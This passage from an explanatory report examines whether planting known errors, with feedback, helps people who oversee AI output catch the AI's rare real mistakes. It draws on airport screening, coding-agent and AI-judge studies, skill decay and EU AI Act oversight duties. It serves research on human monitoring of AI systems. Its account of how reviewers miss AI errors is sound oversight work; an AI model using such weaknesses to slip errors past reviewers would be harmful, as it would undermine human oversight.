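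Extra false alarms could be the greater drawback. If 30 of the 10,000 women have cancer and planting raises the hit rate from 70% to 75%, radiologists will find one or two more cancers. If it also raises the share of healthy women they call back by one percentage point, about 100 more healthy women will need further tests. Planted cancers would help most if they made radiologists better at seeing tumours, but the experiments that used images resembling tumours found no sign of that.

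### Why proof is scarce

A direct test would compare the share of real errors that reviewers catch with and without planted errors. The number of real errors it needs in each group is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For hit rates of 60% and 80%, n is about 81.

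At one error per 1,000 items, reviewers in each group would have to check about 81,000 items to encounter 81 errors. Detecting a smaller effect would require checking far more items.

| Hit rates to be told apart | Real errors needed per group | Items per group at one error per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 81 | 81,000 |
| 70% and 80% | 293 | 293,000 |
| 68.7% and 74.4% | about 980 | about 980,000 |
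| 75% and 80% | about 1,090 | about 1,090,000 |

In their last experiment, Becker and colleagues found hit rates of 68.7% without planted targets and 74.4% with them. An employer who expects a gain of that size would need nearly two million items across the two groups.

Someone also has to check every item again to find the errors that the reviewers missed. Even in the easiest case, with 162,000 items in total, a second check of five minutes per item would take 13,500 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work for one person.

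The second check will miss errors too, and this makes planting look less effective than it is. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors without planting and 80% with it, and the second checker finds half of what they miss. Of 100 errors in the group without planting, the reviewers catch 60 and the checker finds 20 more, so the hit rate appears to be 60 out of 80, or 75%. In the group with planting, it appears to be 80 out of 90, or 89%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the study needs about 140,000 items per group instead of 81,000.

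Real bombs are too rare for an airport to run such a study with them, but it could use covert tests, in which the testers know where every item is. Buser and colleagues had results from 1,184 tests over four years. If the airport had randomly assigned half of its screeners to work without planted threats, and each group had faced half of the tests, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 72% and 79%. In practice it would need somewhat more tests, because the same screener often takes several, and those results are not independent.

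Regulators in many countries require TIP, so an airport there can't turn it off for half of its staff. It could instead plant threats in 1% of bags for some screeners and 4% for others, both within the usual range, although the difference in real detection would probably be smaller. Regulators could run the trial more easily because they can grant exemptions and combine results from several airports. They would need about 1,600 covert tests to distinguish a detection rate of 73% from one of 79%, a gap about as large as the laboratory gain. The TSA planned more than 2,500 covert tests a year in 2008 and 2009, so if all of these had involved items hidden in baggage, it could have finished such a trial in about eight months.

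## Human review of AI output that is mostly correct

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 reports and 990 are right. The person who checks them spends nearly all her time confirming correct work, like a baggage screener. She could become more reluctant to flag errors, come to trust the system because it is usually right, or find that careful checking isn't worth the effort.

The closest evidence that rarity itself matters here comes from people who label data for AI systems that detect rare events. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that labellers missed a larger share of targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when targets were rarer. Combining several people's labels usually reduced misses, but not in one set at 10% prevalence, where individual labellers missed more than half of the targets. In that situation, a majority vote increases misses.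 If each labeller independently misses 60% of targets, a majority of three misses 65% and a majority of five misses 68%.

Checking an AI's work still differs from labelling, and it differs from screening in several ways. A reviewer can look straight at a bug and see nothing wrong, whereas a screener who looks at the right part of an X-ray can usually see the gun. In one task from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent wrote a function to add up a customer's charges. The function ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with cancelled charges revealed this. To find the bug, a reviewer had to read the code closely, or think of entering a charge with an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero.

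A reviewer who never thinks of that test gains little by flagging code on weaker evidence. She has almost nothing to help her tell the faulty function from a correct one, so she would mostly flag more correct code.

The errors can also change from one AI model to the next, whereas a gun will look much the same on an X-ray in ten years. A reviewer who has learned to look for invented references may find that the next model rarely invents them but misreads tables. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, people looked first at shapes that resembled the planted targets, so planting errors copied from an old model could draw a reviewer's attention to the wrong places.

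Finally, a screener forms her own judgement from the image, whereas someone reviewing AI output usually sees the AI's answer first, often with a fluent explanation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model got 76 of them (62%) wrong. When people were shown the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Rarity can't explain this result because errors were common, and planting more would not necessarily have helped.

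### Overseeing a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, complete two rounds of three short tasks with the coding agent. Each round contained one correct solution, one visible failure and one silent defect. Automatic checks exposed the visible failure, and a comment explained it, but the silent defect passed the same checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

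They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows where the others slipped through.

| How far the participant got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

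(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps.)

Most participants checked the agent's work, but many of their checks could not have found the defect. For instance, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Their confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to which work needed a second look. Time spent was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairs.

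#### After a visible failure

Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people check more carefully, but that the effect may wear off after a single correct result.

This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because the 11 tasks came from just six people. The drop to 9% is also odd. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if a failure made people more alert and the effect then faded, their success rate should have returned to about 39%. The rise from 39% to 50% is small for so few tasks, and the overall rate was almost the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

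Occasional planted errors can't keep a reviewer alert this way if the effect is real and that brief. If 5% of items, chosen at random, contained planted errors, only about one real error in 20 would come right after a planted one.

#### After seeing their results

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second.

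This comes close to planting errors and telling reviewers whether they caught them. But every participant saw their results, so the improvement could have come from practice with the tasks and the software. One participant said that failing a task he thought he had done well made him suspect "a trap in the questions". Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people perform when nearly all the work is correct. And since all the defects were planted, we can't tell from it whether people became better at finding the mistakes that coding agents make on their own.

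### Experts checking an AI judge

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested reviewers on a less clear-cut task. Its AI system watches teaching videos and scores them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its explanation, rated how much they agreed with it, and could change their own score.

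Dong and colleagues altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. After removing unsuitable cases, they analysed 26 planted errors and 80 scores that were roughly correct. An error counted as caught if the expert rated her agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores.

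| Size of the planted error | Share caught | d′, given 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

Even when an error was four points, the largest possible on this 1-to-5 scale, the experts failed to object 45% of the time. Part of the reason may be that teaching quality is a matter of opinion. The experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, so a two-point error could look like an ordinary disagreement.

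The experts changed their own scores only 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was roughly correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But each expert had already recorded a score, so keeping it was usually the right response to a planted error. Only about 11 of the experts' 312 scores on these items moved towards the planted error and away from the correct answer.

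In many workplaces, though, the AI's answer stands unless the reviewer overrides it. If these experts had worked that way and overridden only the scores they rejected, 56% of the planted errors would have stood. Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may help them catch its errors, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no group that saw the AI's scores first. Reviewers would also have to do the task by hand, which gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

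The experts received no feedback on the planted errors, so the study measures how well they detected errors but can't show whether planting errors improves detection. Dong and colleagues excluded errors that an expert could not verify from the video alone. This makes the test fairer but leaves out mistakes that only someone with specialist knowledge would notice. One video on cell division placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge spotted the error.

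### What nobody has tested

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether planted errors combined with immediate feedback help people who review AI output catch the AI's own rare errors. Such a test would compare how many of those rare errors two similar groups of reviewers caught, one with planted errors and feedback and one without.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes close to part of this design, because it varies how many AI errors people see and whether they occur on easy or hard tasks. But it measures how much people bid to use the AI afterwards, and people can become less willing to use an AI system without getting better at finding its mistakes.

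An older experiment tested a similar remedy. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced failures of the aid, while the others were only told it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later did more to verify the aid's diagnoses. The researchers concluded that this training reduces complacency but might not eliminate it.

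The result supports showing reviewers real examples of an AI system's mistakes before they start work, because a warning alone had less effect. It doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, or whether planted errors during the job would renew it. The aid also diagnosed faults in a fixed simulation, so what participants learned about its failures stayed relevant. That may not be true for an AI model that its developer replaces every few months.

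The missing experiment would be expensive but feasible. Distinguishing a hit rate of 60% from one of 80% takes about 81 unplanted errors in each group. If 2% of tasks contained such an error, the two groups would need about 8,100 tasks between them. The tasks with silent defects in the coding study took about eight minutes each, so at that speed the reviewers would work for nearly 1,100 hours. The experiment would still be far cheaper than one in live work, because researchers could use stored AI output in which experts had already found the errors, instead of checking every item a second time to find what the reviewers had missed.

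### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer also has to be able to recognise an error once she examines it. In the coding study, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Participants' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

If people stop doing the work themselves, their skill at it may fade. This would be a separate problem from the low-prevalence effect. A skilled reviewer who has become too reluctant to flag errors might recover quickly when errors become common, but one who has forgotten how to do the work would need retraining.

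#### The colonoscopy study

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

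This was an observational study, so the fall could reflect changes in the patients, in the doctors' effort or in working conditions. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so unlike a hit rate, it depends on how many patients have one. If 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods, doctors went from finding one in 71% of those patients to finding one in 56%. But if the share of patients with an adenoma fell from 40% to about 31.5%, doctors found one in about 71% of those patients in both periods.

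Bauer (2026) reports in *The Institutional Window* that other researchers have disputed that AI caused the decline, and that the authors have published a correction restoring a variable missing from their analysis. Bauer also notes that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 procedures. If the decline does reflect lost skill, long experience did not prevent it.

#### How much practice preserves a skill

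Bauer uses a formula, which he credits to Singh and colleagues (2026), for how much work people must keep doing to preserve their skill. Let h be the share of cases that people work through themselves, and π the share in which the AI fails. People gain skill from the failures they work through, at a rate φ, and lose it at a rate γ on the cases they leave to the AI. Their skill stays constant when the gain equals the loss:

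φπh = γ(1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

For radiology, Bauer uses γ = 0.45, φ = 0.40 and an AI failure rate of 10%, so h = 0.45/(0.04 + 0.45), or about 92%. If the failure rate fell to 1%, h would rise to 99%. With better AI, people would therefore have to do more of the work themselves, because they would be less likely to learn anything from each case.

Bauer makes clear that the radiology values are rough guesses. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. This seems too pessimistic, since a radiologist who reads a scan without help and then learns the right answer can surely gain something even if the AI would have been right. Bauer calculates that if people learn half as much from a correct AI output as from a failure, the required share at a 10% failure rate drops from 92% to 67%. At a 1% failure rate it would be 69%, so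 making the AI more reliable would hardly change the required share.

Planted errors could supply some of the missing failures. Under the original formula, people must do 99% of the work when the natural failure rate is 1%. Planting errors in another 5% of cases would reduce that share to about 95%, if people learned as much from planted failures as from real ones. People would still do nearly all the work, so in this model planting errors can't replace practice.

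*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people become expert checkers partly by doing routine junior work. If companies automate that work, fewer people will learn enough to check the AI later.

#### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. More skilled staff detect more errors with or without the checker, but their skill adds less when the checker is working well. The organisation therefore has less reason to pay for practice as the checker improves.

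The table shows their numerical example, in which staff raise false alarms on 5% of correct items and the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
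| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. The organisation in the example counts the full harm from every missed error and chooses the combination of practice and errors with the lowest total burden, so its misses don't come from carelessness. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the worst, so the best checker is still worth having. The danger is in treating human reviewers as a backup without asking how well they would do alone.

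Retraining may come too late to help. Gan and Gan give the example of a team that loses 10% of its skill each period and whose new training takes four periods to take effect. To stay above the required skill level until then, the team must start 37% above it.

#### Testing people with and without the machine

An organisation can find out how much its reviewers depend on a checker by testing them with and without it. Gan and Gan recommend using cases that the reviewers haven't seen and whose correct answers are known. Where natural errors are too rare, they suggest planting some.

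Their model gives a simple prediction. If a person and a checker provide independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add up:

(d′ together)² = (d′ of the person alone)² + (d′ of the checker alone)²

Suppose reviewers have a d′ of 1.5 without the checker, and the checker has a d′ of 2.5 alone. Together they should reach √(2.25 + 6.25), or about 2.9, and catch 90% of errors with false alarms on 5% of correct items. If their joint d′ in the test is only 2.5, they catch 80% at the same false-alarm rate, which is no better than the checker alone.

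In that case, the reviewers may be accepting the checker's result. But they may also be missing the same errors as the checker, or the checker may output only "pass" or "fail" without showing how close the decision was. Gan and Gan point out that the comparison measures the total loss but doesn't identify its cause.

Such tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 correct items, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.5. A test of this size can detect a serious weakness, but not a small decline from one test to the next.

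Some professions already require regular practice. Gan and Gan report that US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the previous 90 days. US reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an annual operating test. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check automated work, including a minimum amount of checking without the machine and supervised work for anyone who falls below that minimum.

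### Designing planted errors for AI output

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors in AI agents' output to see whether the person in charge catches them. If she misses one, her employer could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. The paper also recommends regular practice without AI. This position paper doesn't test these ideas, but other studies show some of the practical difficulties.

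#### Making the errors realistic

An employer could start by planting mistakes that reviewers or clients have already found in the same model's work. These are realistic, but they leave out errors that nobody has noticed. A careful audit of ordinary output would find some of those and show how common each kind of error is.

It is difficult to invent errors that are hard to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. His first set was so easy that AI models found nearly all of them. In the final set, the best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. The study didn't test people, but an employer who plants errors only by changing numbers and words wouldn't learn whether its reviewers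 notice missing information.

A planted error can leave clues that a natural one wouldn't. If someone changes a sales figure in a table but leaves the total and the summary unchanged, the reviewer can catch the error by adding up the column. A model that misread the figure at the start might have used the wrong value throughout the report. Whoever plants the error would need to carry it through the rest of the document to make it equally hard to find.

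Someone must also confirm that the altered item is wrong. Litvak checked only some of his 100 errors by hand and admits he is somewhat uneasy about the rest. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, accepted a planted error only if it passed an automatic validity check. Such a check can confirm that an edit is in the right place, but an expert may still have to decide whether it makes a scientific argument wrong.

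Some errors are also harder to catch than others. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, a difference that a pilot had not revealed. A reviewer's score could therefore depend more on which errors she received than on how well she checked. The employer should test each planted error on several people and give every reviewer a similar mix.

#### Removing them before release

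An employer that plants a wrong figure in a contract or a bug in code has to make sure the error never ends up in the final version. It should release only the original, with any corrections the reviewer made to other parts, and the software should block release until it has confirmed that the planted error is gone.

The employer has to remove almost every planted error before the documents reach clients. If 10,000 documents contained 10 real errors, a gain like the one in the last experiment by Becker and colleagues would mean that reviewers caught only about half an extra error on average. If the employer planted 500 errors to achieve this, nearly all of the benefit would be lost if just one planted error in 1,000 reached a client and did as much harm as a real one.

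Planting errors is a greater problem with AI agents that act while they work, because an agent may send a message, delete a file or build several further steps on the error before anyone can restore the original. It would be safer to plant errors in a simulated copy of the task, or in a proposed action that the system can't carry out. Reviewers might recognise the simulation, so the employer would have to make it look like ordinary work.

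#### Replacing the library

Airports replace planted images mainly because screeners come to recognise them. An employer that plants errors in AI output has to replace them for the same reason, and must also revise its set of errors whenever the AI model changes. Before relying on the old errors, it could audit a sample of the new model's work and remove the kinds that no longer occur. A few of those may be worth keeping in case a later update brings them back.

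Until the employer has found enough of the new model's mistakes, a high score on the old errors is weak evidence of how well reviewers will catch the new ones. Real errors are least familiar during this period, so the employer may want to add a second reviewer or check more of the output itself.

#### Scoring false alarms and explanations

To measure false alarms, the employer also needs items without errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* includes an unaltered copy of each paper for this purpose. But published papers and AI drafts can contain errors even when none were planted, so experts should first confirm that these items are correct.

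A reviewer checking code or a long report should have to identify the error and explain what is wrong with it. If she only had to flag the item, she might object to a harmless sentence and get credit for an error three pages later. An employer could also record whether she fixed the error correctly, because participants in the coding study recognised four defects that they failed to fix.

Feedback could use the same detail. When she misses the refund bug, for example, the message could show the test that would have exposed it. Participants in the coding study checked more successfully in the second round, though no more often, so showing people what to check may help more than telling them to be careful. Nobody has compared the two kinds of feedback on AI output.

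Scores can also change people's behavior for the worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well. A reviewer who fears a bad score might concentrate on finding planted errors and neglect kinds of mistake that are never planted.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Gan and Gan, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

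These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Neither article prescribes a test with planted errors or sets a minimum hit rate. Gan and Gan add that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they would still be competent when an automated component is unavailable. EU aviation rules, by contrast, require extra training for baggage screeners who score below a threshold on planted threats. An organisation could use planted errors as evidence that its human oversight of AI is effective, but it would have to decide for itself which errors to plant, what the passing score is and how to respond to a failure.
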